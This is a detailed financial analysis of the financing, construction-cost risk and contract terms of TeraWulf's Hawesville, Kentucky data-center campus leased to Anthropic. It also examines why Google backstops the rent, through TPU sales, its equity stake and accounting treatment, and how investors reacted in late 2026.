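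On the November earnings call, Nazar Khan, TeraWulf's technology chief, said the engineering and drawings were about 90% complete and would be finished by 1 December, according to Griffin. Workers were already installing piles, the deep supports under the foundations. Khan also said the project was more than 80% complete on long-lead equipment and would reach 100% by year-end. Such equipment typically includes transformers, switchgear and backup generators, which can take a year or more to arrive.

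Khan was probably talking about orders rather than deliveries. If so, a transformer that TeraWulf or Fluor orders in December 2026 and receives a year later would arrive just as the first halls are due, so it would have to go to one of the later buildings.

Google's first agreement will start sooner if Fluor completes one building before moving its crews to the next than if it opens a few halls in each. Lenders would then have Google's support earlier, although Anthropic would pay the same rent for the same number of open halls either way.

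### What the campus will cost

Cost estimates have risen since March, when Construction Dive reported Cleanview's estimate of $3 billion to $4 billion. In July, *TeraWulf-Anthropic Deal Paves Way for Kentucky Data Center Construction* (Funderburk, 2026) estimated construction spending at about $4 billion. By August the total was up to $4.5 billion, according to Traderzeitung's *TeraWulf* (2026). In November TeraWulf gave a range of $10 million to $12 million per megawatt of critical IT load, or $4.0 billion to $4.8 billion for 401 MW.

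Part of the increase comes from the project growing beyond the roughly 370 MW of computing that TeraWulf had earlier planned. But Hawesville also costs more per megawatt than TeraWulf's other campuses. TeraWulf expects Lake Mariner to cost about $8.9 million per megawatt, and The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf Expands AI Infrastructure With $9.5 Billion Fluidstack Joint Venture* (2025) gave a range of $8 million to $10 million for Abernathy in Texas. Hawesville will cost 12% to 35% more per megawatt than Lake Mariner, even though the site came with a large grid connection.

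Other developers face rising costs too. Cipher Mining's chief executive, Tyler Page, responded to concerns about costs on the company's results call in November. He said Cipher had become more cautious and now settled a building's design before signing a lease, according to 金融界's *Cipher Mining(CIFR.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

TeraWulf agreed on the rent with Anthropic in July, four months before Khan described the drawings as 90% complete. Each extra $1 million per megawatt would add about $400 million to the cost, equal to about five months of average rent. At Lake Mariner, Fluidstack agreed to higher rent to pay for changes it had asked for. Anthropic might do the same, but it would have little reason to pay more if the extra cost came from higher steel or labor prices.

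#### The room for an overrun

Faisal wrote that the $5 billion of bonds and $1 billion of TeraWulf's own money would pay for the three buildings and the power infrastructure serving them. The $6 billion total is about $15 million per megawatt, and at least $1.2 billion more than the top of TeraWulf's construction estimate.

Interest probably accounts for much of the difference, since Raylan Data will owe it before most of the rent arrives. At the New York bonds' rate of 7.75%, eighteen months of interest on $5 billion would be about $580 million. If construction cost $4.8 billion, about $620 million would remain for bankers' fees, cash reserves, any power equipment not included in TeraWulf's cost range, and unexpected costs. The project could then absorb an overrun of at most 13%, and probably less, before it needed new money.

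### Who pays if costs rise

Who pays for a cost overrun depends on how the contract sets Fluor's pay. Under a fixed-price contract, the owner pays an agreed sum and the contractor covers any overrun. The contractor charges extra for taking that risk and keeps the savings if the work costs less than expected.

Under a cost-plus contract, the owner reimburses the contractor's costs and adds a fee. The owner pays for any overrun, so the contractor has less reason to prevent one. A guaranteed-maximum-price contract works the same way up to a ceiling, above which the contractor pays. If costs come in below the ceiling, the owner usually keeps the savings or shares them with the contractor.

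The table uses invented numbers to show what the owner pays for a building that both sides expect to cost $1 billion. The example assumes that the two contracts that reimburse costs each include a $50 million fee, and that the owner keeps all the savings.

| Actual cost of the work | Fixed price of $1.15 billion | Cost-plus | Guaranteed maximum of $1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900 million | $1.15 billion | $950 million | $950 million |
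| $1 billion | $1.15 billion | $1.05 billion | $1.05 billion |
| $1.3 billion | $1.15 billion | $1.35 billion | $1.2 billion |

If the work cost $1.3 billion, the contractor would lose $150 million under the fixed price and $100 million under the guaranteed maximum, but would still earn its $50 million fee under cost-plus. The guaranteed maximum in this example is higher than the fixed price because, under that contract, the contractor can't keep the savings from projects that come in under budget to offset its losses on those that go over.

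TeraWulf and Fluor have chosen a guaranteed maximum price, but in November they were still setting it as engineering and procurement advanced, Griffin reported. This approach is common because finished drawings and firm equipment prices let a contractor accept a lower maximum, without the large allowance for surprises it would have to add when working from rough drawings.

Until TeraWulf and Fluor agree on the ceiling, TeraWulf probably bears most of the risk of higher costs. Khan said the contract includes cost protections, which may limit some costs in the meantime, but Griffin doesn't describe them. On Khan's timetable, Fluor would have complete drawings in December and the last long-lead equipment by the end of the year, so a final ceiling might not come until early 2027. TeraWulf planned to start selling the bonds in December, so investors may have to lend before the ceiling is set.

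Even a final ceiling would leave TeraWulf with some risk. Contractors can usually charge more if the owner changes the design or if the ground is worse than the surveys showed. The site is a former smelter, so crews may well find old foundations or contaminated soil, though they should find most of these problems early, while installing the piles. The ceiling would also not cover the interest TeraWulf owes its lenders.

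### Fluor's position

Fluor has good reason to be careful about the guaranteed maximum price, which exposes it to some of the risk of a fixed-price contract. It lost more than $1 billion in 2019, partly because of overruns on fixed-price projects, and has since favored contracts that reimburse its costs.

Fluor also doesn't depend on data centers for work. In August 2026, its chief executive, Jim Breuer, said electricity projects suited the company better than the data centers they supply (Loria 2026, *Fluor targets energy over data centers*). Fluor was already preparing Hawesville at the time, so Breuer was not ruling out data center work. But a contractor with plenty of other projects can hold out for a comfortable price ceiling.

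Fluor's new awards in the third quarter were the highest on record, and its backlog of unfinished work was the largest this decade, according to *Fluor eyes 25 potential megaprojects with average value of $4.5B* (Obando, 2026). Breuer said the backlog includes data centers, gas-fired power plants, copper and life sciences. Fluor signed the Hawesville contract after the quarter ended, so the record awards probably don't include it.

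The 25 potential projects in Obando's headline would be worth about $112 billion together and would average about the size of Hawesville. Fluor won't win them all, but if it wins many, they could compete with Hawesville for Fluor's best managers and engineers, and for electricians if they are nearby. Fluor runs the Hawesville project from a data-center office in Greenville, South Carolina, which may keep at least the design team separate from the company's power and mining work.

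### Who pays if the halls are late

Khan said the contract also includes schedule protections. In construction contracts, these are usually delay damages, a set sum the contractor owes for each day it is late. Contracts normally limit the total and excuse delays the contractor didn't cause, such as those from extreme weather. Accounts of the Hawesville contract give neither a daily rate nor a limit.

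A one-month delay to the whole campus would postpone about $79 million of average rent, while about $32 million of interest would still be due at the assumed 7.75% rate. If Fluor's contract were worth $3 billion and capped delay damages at 10%, the maximum of $300 million would cover about nine months of interest but less than four months of rent. If each hall's 20-year term runs from its own commencement date, most of the rent would be delayed rather than lost, so the interest is the more urgent problem.

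A delay could be expensive for Anthropic too, even if it paid no rent on the late halls. If Anthropic had bought the expected $10 billion of computers and related equipment on the original schedule and planned to use them for five years, leaving them idle for six months would waste a tenth of their useful life, worth about $1 billion. It could reduce the loss by delaying deliveries or using the computers elsewhere.

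Published accounts of the lease don't cover what Anthropic can do if a data hall is delivered late. Data-center tenants often get free rent for a short delay. It is also unclear whether Anthropic could cancel the lease after a long delay. Hut 8's lease in Louisiana doesn't allow cancellation for that reason.

TeraWulf would be the first to pay for anything that Fluor's ceiling and delay damages didn't cover. Its chief executive, Paul Prager, said on the November call that the company had all the equity it needed under its current plan. A large overrun would change that plan, and TeraWulf's existing business could contribute little toward the cost. TeraWulf had an operating loss of $88.2 million in the third quarter and net debt of $3.4 billion, according to 송.

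TeraWulf could sell more shares, but raising money that way has become more expensive. Raising $500 million would have taken about 26 million new shares at the April price of $19, and would take about 43 million at the 4 November closing price of $11.70.

If TeraWulf couldn't or wouldn't put in more money, the lenders would have to either pay to finish the campus or try to sell it unfinished. Lenders to unfinished projects often ask the parent company for a completion guarantee, a promise to pay whatever it takes to finish. A guarantee from TeraWulf would be worth only as much as TeraWulf could raise when it was needed, probably just after bad news about its largest project.

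Lenders can also limit their losses by controlling when the borrower gets the money. TeraWulf described its March bridge loan as "delayed-draw", so Raylan Data could borrow in stages. Bond investors provide all their money at the start, so they usually want the unspent part held in a restricted account. An independent engineer then checks the work before the borrower can withdraw more. If Fluor fell badly behind, the bondholders might recover the cash left in that account, but not what Raylan Data had already spent on the buildings.

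## Why Google guarantees rent on a data center it does not operate

Google could have to pay the rent at Hawesville for years if Anthropic fails, though it will collect none of that rent itself. Its parent, Alphabet, has explained how its data-center backstops work but not why it provides them.

### What Alphabet has said

Alphabet describes the backstops in a note on derivatives in its second-quarter report. It wrote that after a default it can take over a lease "for internal use or to sublease to third parties", so it at least sees a use for the buildings. The company is more open about its guarantees for power equipment, which support its own future electricity supply.

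Google has also been fairly open about selling chips. For years, customers mostly had to rent TPUs through Google Cloud. Google announced on an earnings call that it would sell TPUs directly to customers for their own data centers, The Information reported. Alphabet recorded its first revenue from these sales in the second quarter of 2026 and expected most of the revenue from the deals it had signed to arrive in 2027. In the third quarter, it called TPU systems "a meaningful contributor to revenue growth", according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026).

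Alphabet's second-quarter report discusses both the chips and the backstops but doesn't connect them. The only stated reason for the Hawesville backstop comes from TeraWulf, which wanted cheaper long-term debt. 凤凰网 suggested that Google may be trying to win orders for its TPUs, but cited no source.

### Selling chips

The strongest evidence for that motive is an internal Google calculation in which future TPU revenue far exceeded what the company might owe on the guarantees. Two people familiar with Google's decisions described the calculation, according to Wallstreetcn. The Next Web's *Google has promised to pay $44bn of rent* gave the same explanation, that a guarantee helps a developer borrow cheaply enough to build a data center, which then needs chips.

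Anthropic has become a very large customer for those chips. In October 2025 it announced that it would use up to a million TPUs. The reported agreements now include:

| Agreement | Size | How Anthropic gets the computing |
|---|---|---|
| First large TPU purchase, financed in June 2026 | About 1 gigawatt, or roughly a million TPUs, for $35 billion | Leases the chips from a financing company |
| April 2026 agreement | About 3.5 gigawatts, from 2027 through 2031 | Google sells the hardware to Broadcom, which supplies it to Anthropic |
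| Google Cloud commitment | About $200 billion over five years, for 5 gigawatts | Rents servers from Google |

The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet* gives the sizes of the first and third agreements, based on reporting by the Financial Times and The Information. InterCapital, an investment site, gave the dates for the second. The cloud commitment may overlap with the other two.

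At $35 billion per gigawatt, another 3.5 gigawatts would cost about $123 billion. That is close to the $128 billion of purchase commitments that Broadcom lists through 2028, nearly all for TPUs. The two hardware deals would total about $158 billion, consistent with the more than $150 billion reported in Channel Insider's *Google Anchors $200 Billion AI Financing Push for Anthropic’s TPU Buildout* (2026).

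Broadcom also helps Anthropic finance the chips. For the first gigawatt, Morgan Stanley helped set up a company that bought the chips with money from outside investors, mainly Apollo and Blackstone, and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom promised to cover most of the cost if Anthropic stops paying. The Decoder put that guarantee at about $30 billion, and capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* put it at $29 billion.

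#### Why chip sales need backed buildings

The chips also need buildings with power, and Google could not count on the established AI cloud companies to provide them. Executives at Nebius, Lambda and CoreWeave, three of the best-known, told The Information that they had no plans to adopt TPUs soon. Lambda's finance chief, Chuck Fisher, said, "We bleed green at Lambda," referring to Nvidia's color.

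Google turned instead to former bitcoin miners, which had power but weak credit. By the summer of 2026, it had backed about 2.4 gigawatts of projects by these miners and other developers. If all of that capacity were used for TPUs, it could supply more than half of the 4.5 gigawatts in Anthropic's two hardware deals.

The guarantees also seem to make borrowing cheaper for TPU projects. The Decoder reported that Google-backed projects borrow at a median rate of 7.1%, compared with 9.3% for cloud companies that rely on Nvidia chips. On $5 billion of bonds, that gap would come to $110 million a year in interest. Analysts at Jefferies, an investment bank, called it "a structural cost-of-capital disadvantage" for companies that depend on Nvidia. The guarantees may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups probably differ in other ways, such as the length of their leases.

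#### Will Hawesville hold TPUs?

No published account of the Hawesville deal names the chips that Anthropic will install. ServerNews mentioned Anthropic's TPU purchase in its report on the campus but did not say that any of those chips would go there. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* listed New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana as the reported locations for the first gigawatt. Kentucky's absence means little because the list dates from June 2026 and Anthropic signed the Hawesville lease in July.

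Hawesville's schedule fits the second hardware deal better. Broadcom is due to supply those chips from 2027, and the campus should open between late 2027 and mid-2028. At about 401 MW, it could house roughly a ninth of the chips. Google is unlikely to guarantee rent on a building for Nvidia chips, so Anthropic will most likely use TPUs there, at least at first.

Anthropic has alternatives to Google's TPUs, though. InterCapital reported that Anthropic has secured up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, and The Information has reported talks with Samsung about making a custom chip for Anthropic. Published accounts of the credit support agreements mention no requirement to use TPUs.

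#### Does the calculation work at Hawesville?

TeraWulf expects Anthropic to spend about $10 billion on computers and related equipment for the campus. If Anthropic spent all of that on TPUs, and Google kept a hypothetical 20% as profit after paying its suppliers, Google would make $2 billion.

The cost of the guarantee is harder to estimate. In June 2026 Alphabet valued its backstop liability at about 1.9% of the most it could owe. If its maximum exposure at Hawesville were the full $19 billion of rent, the same percentage would be about $350 million. At that cost, the deal would be worth doing for Google.

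The guarantee looks much worse for Google if Anthropic fails soon after the campus opens. Google could then owe more in rent than the chip sale is worth, unless it could use the space, find another tenant or make a termination payment. The executives' calculation therefore depends on a default being unlikely, or on the building staying useful after one.

Later chip sales could improve Google's return. AI hardware lasts about four to six years, so Anthropic would probably replace its computers three or four times during a 20-year lease. But Google's support could end in 2028, and by the first replacement Anthropic might prefer another company's chips.

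### Google's stake in Anthropic

Google also owns part of Anthropic, its customer. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet's investments gained $99 billion in the second quarter of 2026, mainly because of Anthropic and SpaceX. After tax, the gains added $77.1 billion to net income, more than two-thirds of Alphabet's profit for the quarter.

At the end of June, Alphabet held $124.3 billion of shares in private companies, most of it in one company it did not name. SpaceX had already gone public, so the company is almost certainly Anthropic. Alphabet had revalued $87.9 billion of these holdings during the quarter. If all of that was Anthropic stock, Google owned about 9% of Anthropic at the $965 billion valuation that InterCapital gave.

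That is a rough estimate, because the revalued holdings may include other companies and Google may hold some of its investment in another form. According to court documents, Google's stake was 14% in early 2025, before Anthropic sold many more shares to other investors.

Google has promised to invest more. Alphabet's June figures include $20 billion that it would pay in stages through 2030 to an unnamed private company, again probably Anthropic, if the company meets operating and financial targets. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reported in October that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. The later figure may reflect terms that the companies agreed on after June.

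Google owns 9% of Anthropic, so it gains if extra computing helps Anthropic grow. A 1% rise in its $88 billion stake would be worth $880 million, more than the estimated cost of all Google's backstops in June. But Google would bear all of the guarantee's risk and get only 9% of any increase in Anthropic's value. The rest would go to other shareholders, including Amazon, which has not guaranteed the rent at Hawesville. The stake makes the deal more attractive to Google, but it would be a weak reason for the deal without the chip sales.

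The value of Alphabet's stake in Anthropic is also becoming more visible. Before Anthropic listed in November 2026, Alphabet revalued the stake mainly when Anthropic sold shares to investors at a new price. Alphabet will now probably have to use the market price every quarter, as it does with its SpaceX shares. Gains on such stakes can reverse quickly. In the third quarter, before Anthropic's listing, Alphabet lost a net $8.66 billion on equity securities, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

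### Keeping the cost out of the capital budget

Google could have supported Anthropic by building or leasing a data center itself. Guaranteeing the rent instead creates a contingent liability, which does not count as capital spending.

Under US accounting rules, a company that builds a data center records the cost as capital spending during construction. A company that leases one records the value of the future rent as a liability when the lease starts, along with an asset of similar value for the right to use the building. A company that guarantees another company's rent normally records a liability at the start for the guarantee's estimated value, which is usually far below the maximum payment. It increases that liability if it later expects a larger loss.

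Alphabet uses that last method for its power-equipment guarantees, but it accounts for the data-center backstops as credit derivatives, so it must re-estimate their value every quarter and include any change in its profit. In both cases, the maximum Alphabet could owe appears only in the notes to the accounts.

The table applies the three choices to Hawesville. The lease figure is average rent discounted at 4.8%, the average rate on the dollar bonds Alphabet sold in early 2026. The guarantee figure is the earlier estimate of $350 million.

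| If Google had | Its accounts would show |
|---|---|
| Built the campus | $4.0 billion to $4.8 billion of capital spending |
| Leased the campus | A liability of about $12 billion once every hall had opened |
| Guaranteed Anthropic's rent | A liability of about $350 million |

Hawesville alone makes little difference to Alphabet's budget. Rijo calculated that Alphabet needed to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its 2026 plan, which implies a total of $195 billion to $205 billion for the year. Building Hawesville would cost about 2% of that total, or what Alphabet spends in seven to nine days at its third-quarter pace.

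The savings matter more across the whole program. At Hawesville's cost per megawatt, the 2.4 gigawatts that Google had backed by the summer would cost $24 billion to $29 billion to build, or about an eighth of Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026. Alphabet has little cash to spare for that, because its third-quarter spending on property and equipment exceeded its operating cash flow by $9.1 billion, the second quarterly shortfall in a row. That quarter it raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares.

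At the end of September, Alphabet's other commitments outside the capital budget included $924.4 billion of future purchases and $130.5 billion for data-center and energy leases that had not yet started (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

Moody's analysts David Gonzales and Alastair Drake have warned that, for the lease commitments of the five largest US cloud companies, "the accounting liability is unlikely to reflect certain plausible future scenarios", The Next Web reported. The same applies to a backstop, because its recorded value is an average across possible outcomes and the largest losses come in unlikely ones.

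The budget helps explain why Google chose a guarantee over building or leasing the campus, but not why it wanted to help Anthropic.

### Fees and a claim on the site

The fee for the Hawesville backstop is probably too small to be Google's main reason for providing it. Even a fee of $50 million a year would equal less than three hours of Alphabet's operating income at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

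A claim on the building could be worth much more. "It's very hard to find powered data centers, powered land," Raj Mirpuri, an Nvidia vice president, said, according to The Next Web. Google has the same problem. The total it owed on leases that had not yet started, for data centers and other sites, rose by more than half between June and September 2026, though the later total also includes energy leases. In June it agreed to pay about $5.8 billion under a single short-term lease, according to Alphabet.

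If Anthropic stopped paying, Google could move its own computers into Hawesville without waiting years for a grid connection. That would be more useful if Anthropic had failed because it lost customers to Google or OpenAI, since demand for computing might still be strong and Google could fill the campus. In an industry-wide slump, Google might already have more space than it needed.

Google would also lose the claim when Anthropic's credit rating became high enough to release Google from the backstop. The claim makes the guarantee safer while it lasts, but is a poor way for Google to secure long-term space.

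### The argument over circular financing

Critics worry that Google is helping to create demand for its own products, because it invests in Anthropic, sells it chips and cloud computing, and guarantees the rent on buildings where Anthropic uses those chips. In The Information's *AMD Revenue Jumps 38%, Anthropic's $200B Google Deal* (May 2026), two reporters discussed whether circular financing was fueling the AI boom. The Decoder pointed out that Google is both investor and supplier in these deals, and warned that the whole structure could unravel if AI companies' revenue stops growing.

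If Anthropic fills Hawesville with TPUs financed like its first gigawatt, the money and promises would move roughly like this:

1. Google and other investors buy shares in Anthropic, which gives it cash.
2. Google promises to back Anthropic's rent, and bond investors lend TeraWulf the money to build the campus.
3. Google sells TPU hardware to Broadcom. Outside investors fund a company that buys the hardware from Broadcom and leases it to Anthropic, with Broadcom guaranteeing much of the cost.
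4. Anthropic uses money from customers and investors to pay rent to TeraWulf for the building and to the financing company for the chips.
5. Google records revenue from the chips. If investors expect the extra computing to help Anthropic grow, Google's shares in Anthropic may also rise, which adds to its reported profit.

A hypothetical example shows why the first step worries critics. Google invests $10 billion in Anthropic, which spends it all on TPUs that cost Google $6 billion to make. Google reports $10 billion of revenue and $4 billion of profit, but it has $6 billion less cash than before, plus $10 billion of Anthropic shares. The profit lasts only if the shares keep their value, which depends on Anthropic finding customers who pay with money that did not come from Google.

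A guarantee changes the example because outside lenders provide the cash. Google can then support a larger purchase without spending anything upfront, but it takes on a risk that those lenders would otherwise bear or refuse.

#### Anthropic's revenue

The best reply is that Anthropic has real customers and a great deal of money. Its revenue rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter of 2026 to $17 billion, according to 金融界, which cited the Financial Times. It spent $9.9 billion on chips, power and infrastructure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion on hand, and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

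These figures rule out the simplest version of the criticism, because they show that customers currently pay Anthropic more than its computing costs and that it has spent little of its investors' money. Anthropic can also afford Hawesville, where the average rent of $950 million a year would take about 1.4% of its revenue at the third-quarter pace. The guarantee is still useful because Anthropic doesn't have an investment-grade rating and could run out of cash long before a 20-year lease ends.

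Anthropic's finances look less comfortable next to its payment commitments. It went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, as its computing costs rose faster than its revenue. It has committed $895.4 billion to computing, infrastructure and leases, and expects to pay $447.5 billion of that by the end of 2030. Mowshowitz put its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, perhaps using a narrower definition.

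The $447.5 billion in commitments would come to about $105 billion a year if spread evenly from October 2026. If computing costs stayed at 58% of revenue, as in the third quarter, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $180 billion a year, or 2.7 times its third-quarter pace. That seems achievable for a company that grew by nearly half in three months. But the commitments are large enough that a long slowdown would cause trouble, even though the rent at Hawesville is a small part of them.

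The total also doesn't show when payments are due. Analysts at Bernstein, an investment research firm, warned that a contract's full value is a poor guide to any one year's spending because large data centers open in stages. They were writing mainly about OpenAI, but the point also applies to Hawesville.

Critics have a stronger case when a supplier lends its customer the money to pay. Rijo reported that $42 billion of Broadcom notes pay Anthropic's chip rent. The notes carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. If Anthropic used the full amount at once and repaid nothing for five years, the debt would grow to about $65 billion. An arrangement like this lets chip sales continue for a while even if Anthropic's customers aren't yet paying enough to cover them.

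### When the risks arrive together

Google is exposed to Anthropic in several ways that would probably cause losses at the same time, which is called correlated risk. The table leaves out the Hawesville backstop, which Google signed after the date of the latest total.

| Google's exposure | Size | What could happen if Anthropic failed |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in Anthropic | Up to about $88 billion in June 2026, on the estimate above | They could lose most or all of their value |
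| Google Cloud contract | About $200 billion over five years, more than 40% of committed cloud revenue | Google would need other customers for the servers |
| TPU sales through Broadcom | Up to $128 billion through 2028 | Broadcom might try to cut or delay its orders |
| Signed data-center backstops | At most $48.0 billion in September 2026 | Google would owe rent or termination payments on open buildings that Anthropic used |

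Adding these figures would overstate the possible loss. The cloud and chip figures are future sales, not money Google has spent, and only some of the backstops depend on Anthropic. Google could also reuse servers and buildings, but it would have to find new customers for all of them at once, while its most valuable private investment was collapsing.

Suppose Google backs ten projects, each with the 9% chance of default estimated earlier from Alphabet's June valuation. The chance that all ten default is 9% if they all depend on one company, but practically zero if they depend on ten unrelated companies. The average loss is the same either way, so the guarantees could have the same value on Alphabet's balance sheet.

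The truth is somewhere between those cases. Alphabet's executives had looked at the end user behind Fluidstack, so they knew that several leases could depend on Anthropic. They seem to have decided that the extra sales were worth that risk.

Hawesville adds little to Google's total exposure, and the guarantee may end after a year or two. But if Anthropic defaulted during that time, the guarantee would add to Google's problems.

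### What Anthropic gets from a rival

Anthropic has good reasons to accept Google's help, even though Google's Gemini models compete directly with Claude. TeraWulf can borrow more easily with Google guaranteeing the rent, so the campus is more likely to open on time. Anthropic would then run the data center itself for 20 years without funding its construction.

Long leases could also help Anthropic's profit margins. Expensive short-term computing contracts were one reason its operating margin fell, according to company filings reported by 金融界. One of its shorter deals is with SpaceX, which charges it $1.25 billion a month for computing through May 2029. Either company can cancel on 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital, so Anthropic could leave early but could also lose the computers within three months.

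Anthropic also relies on a rival in its deal with SpaceX, whose Colossus data centers came from xAI, the maker of the competing Grok models. Amazon also invests in Anthropic and supplies it with chips. Using several suppliers makes it harder for any one to set the terms, although all of them might want to renegotiate if Anthropic ran into trouble.

Google's support gives it little obvious control over Anthropic. Google has no right to take over the Hawesville lease while Anthropic keeps paying. Court documents from early 2025 showed that Google's shares in Anthropic came with no voting rights or board seat, though those terms may have changed since. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to keep running the company through a special class of shares. Google may have the most influence through funding it can tie to revenue targets, which gives Anthropic a reason to grow quickly.

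Google can profit from a competitor's success through its shares in Anthropic and the chips and cloud servers it provides, even if customers prefer Claude to Gemini. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled from a year earlier to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua.

Competition authorities in the UK and US examined Google's relationship with Anthropic before Google backed its first data-center lease in August 2025. In November 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided not to open a full merger investigation after finding that the partnership had not given Google material influence over Anthropic. That month, the US Department of Justice asked a court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, as part of its case over Google's search business. The department dropped the request in March 2025 and asked instead for advance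 notice of Google's future AI investments.

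## November and December 2026: investors' response and the bond sale

TeraWulf's shares fell 6.6% to close at $11.70 on 4 November, the day it announced Google's support. Other former bitcoin miners fell further. Moadel reported that in afternoon trading, when TeraWulf was down 4%, Cipher was down 18% and IREN, which also builds AI data centers, was down 9%.

### Why the shares fell on good news

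The biggest new worry that day was that Texas had just elected a governor who had pledged a moratorium on data centers. All the sites that Cipher and IREN plan to develop are in Texas, so a moratorium could stop their growth. TeraWulf's campuses are in New York and Kentucky, and it had agreed in July to sell its stake in its one Texas project. The timing also points to the election. The whole group rose on 3 November, before Texas had counted its votes, with IREN gaining 10%.

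A Texas moratorium could help or hurt TeraWulf. Powered sites in other states would become scarcer and more valuable. But other governors might copy it, and TeraWulf already faces local opposition in Hancock County.

*Cipher Q3 Profit Rests on $127M Google Warrant Gain* (Reiner, 2026) reports that Cipher's third-quarter revenue fell 63% from a year earlier. The article appeared on the evening of 4 November, US time. If Cipher published the results before trading ended, they may explain part of the 18% fall in its shares.

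Even before the election, investors were also worried about how these companies would pay for their buildings. In mid-October, JPMorgan downgraded the bonds of Applied Digital, another data-center developer, which was already planning to borrow for three more buildings. *Applied Digital Sinks 4% as Rotation Out of Debt-Funded AI Builders Extends* (Moadel, 2026) described investors moving out of developers that rely on debt. TeraWulf's shares fell 3% that day.

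Google's agreements do little to ease this worry in the short term, because Google's promise for each building takes effect only after TeraWulf finishes it. TeraWulf also wants to fund a larger campus at Muskie, another Kentucky site, where it expects the first 500 MW of electric service to start in 2028, according to Griffin. Another 500 MW depends on a new gas-fired power plant that Kentucky Power, the local utility, expects to have running in 2031, though TeraWulf hopes to get some of that power in 2029.

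If Muskie used the same share of its power for computing as Hawesville, at the same cost per megawatt, the full gigawatt would cost roughly $8 billion to $10 billion to develop. That is more than TeraWulf's market value in early November, so shareholders may reasonably expect the company to sell more stock.

#### What the backstop did to the price

Moadel suggested that Google's support might have limited the fall in TeraWulf's shares while investors mostly sold its peers. That is possible, but the comparison gives no usable estimate of the effect. TeraWulf did 5 percentage points better than IREN that afternoon, or about $300 million of its market value, and 14 points better than Cipher, or almost $900 million. The Texas election alone could explain either gap.

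Investors had also known since July that TeraWulf expected an investment-grade company to support the lease. The share price on 3 November already included some value for that, so any reaction on the 4th was only to the terms and the news that the company was Google. Some of the terms may have disappointed shareholders, especially the late start. TeraWulf also announced the Fluor contract on the 4th, so that day's price reflected both announcements.

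The effect might be small. As a rough calculation, if Google's support lowered the interest rate on $5 billion of five-year bonds by one percentage point, it would save $50 million a year. At a 7.75% discount rate, those savings have a present value of about $200 million, or a little over 3% of TeraWulf's market value. A change of that size would be hard to detect on a day when similar companies fell by 9% and 18%.

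The bond's interest rate should be better evidence of what Google's promise is worth, since the promise mainly protects bondholders. But nobody will know what rate TeraWulf would have paid without it.

### Third-quarter results

A few days later, TeraWulf reported revenue of $76.2 million, up from $44.8 million in the second quarter. Data-center leases brought in $63 million of that, while revenue from bitcoin and other digital assets fell 69.5% from a year earlier to $13.2 million, according to EconoTimes.

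TeraWulf reported net income of about $710 million despite an operating loss of $88.2 million. The profit came from a non-cash gain of about $728 million on warrants, which TeraWulf counts as a liability because their holders can demand shares for almost nothing. When the share price falls, the liability shrinks, and TeraWulf records the decrease as a gain.

Google holds warrants on about 73.5 million TeraWulf shares from the Lake Mariner deals. If those warrants produced the whole gain, TeraWulf's share price must have fallen by about $9.90 during the quarter. The large profit therefore reflected a loss for shareholders, and the warrants Google received for its first backstop lost about as much value as TeraWulf gained on paper.

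Google's warrants also affected Cipher's accounts. Cipher reported a profit of $31.6 million, which included a $127.2 million gain on the warrants. Without that gain, it would have lost about $96 million before any tax effect.

Without the warrant gain, TeraWulf would have lost about $18 million, much less than its operating loss, so something else must have added roughly $70 million. One possible source is the sale of its Abernathy stake for about $80 million more than it had invested.

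Adjusted EBITDA is more useful for judging TeraWulf's business because it leaves out interest, tax, depreciation and items such as the warrant gain. It fell from a profit of $18.1 million a year earlier to a loss of $12.8 million. The company was paying for a much larger organization while most of Lake Mariner was still under construction.

Net debt, which is borrowing minus cash, was $3.4 billion. Spending the $6 billion planned for Hawesville would bring it to around $9 billion, all of it ranking ahead of TeraWulf's shareholders.

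### From $3.5 billion to $5 billion

In July, days after Anthropic signed the lease, TeraWulf planned to borrow about $3.5 billion for Hawesville. Patrick Fleury, its finance chief, expected to combine high-yield bonds with a leveraged loan, according to 金融界's *TeraWulf(WULF.US)拟融资35亿美元建设AI数据中心 首次进军杠杆贷款市场* (2026). It would have been TeraWulf's first leveraged loan. Banks arrange these loans for companies with weak credit and then usually sell them to investment funds. Fleury thought some of the lenders behind TeraWulf's $250 million credit line might take part.

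By early December, the plan was to raise about $5 billion from high-yield bonds and use $1 billion of TeraWulf's own money. Faisal, citing the Financial Times, reported that Morgan Stanley would lead the bond sale, which would start within days. He doesn't mention a loan, so TeraWulf seems to have dropped or postponed that part of the plan.

The two totals may not cover the same work. Faisal wrote that the $3.5 billion was for the first phases of the campus, while the $5 billion is for all three buildings and their power equipment. Expected construction costs had also risen since July. The wider scope and higher costs probably account for most of the increase, but TeraWulf has not published a breakdown.

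Replacing the loan with bonds could make it more expensive for TeraWulf to refinance early. Leveraged loans usually have a floating interest rate, and the borrower can repay them early at little expense. High-yield bonds normally have a fixed rate and are expensive to repay early for an initial period, often two years on a five-year bond. If Anthropic gets its rating in 2028, TeraWulf will want to refinance with cheaper debt. If the usual two-year restriction applied to bonds sold in December 2026, TeraWulf could refinance them at reasonable cost from around the end of 2028.

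Hawesville would also carry more debt for each dollar of rent than TeraWulf's earlier projects.

| Campus | Bonds | Expected yearly rent | Bonds divided by rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abernathy | $1.3 billion | $380 million | 3.4 |
| Lake Mariner | $3.2 billion | $700 million | 4.6 |
| Hawesville | $5 billion | $950 million | 5.3 |

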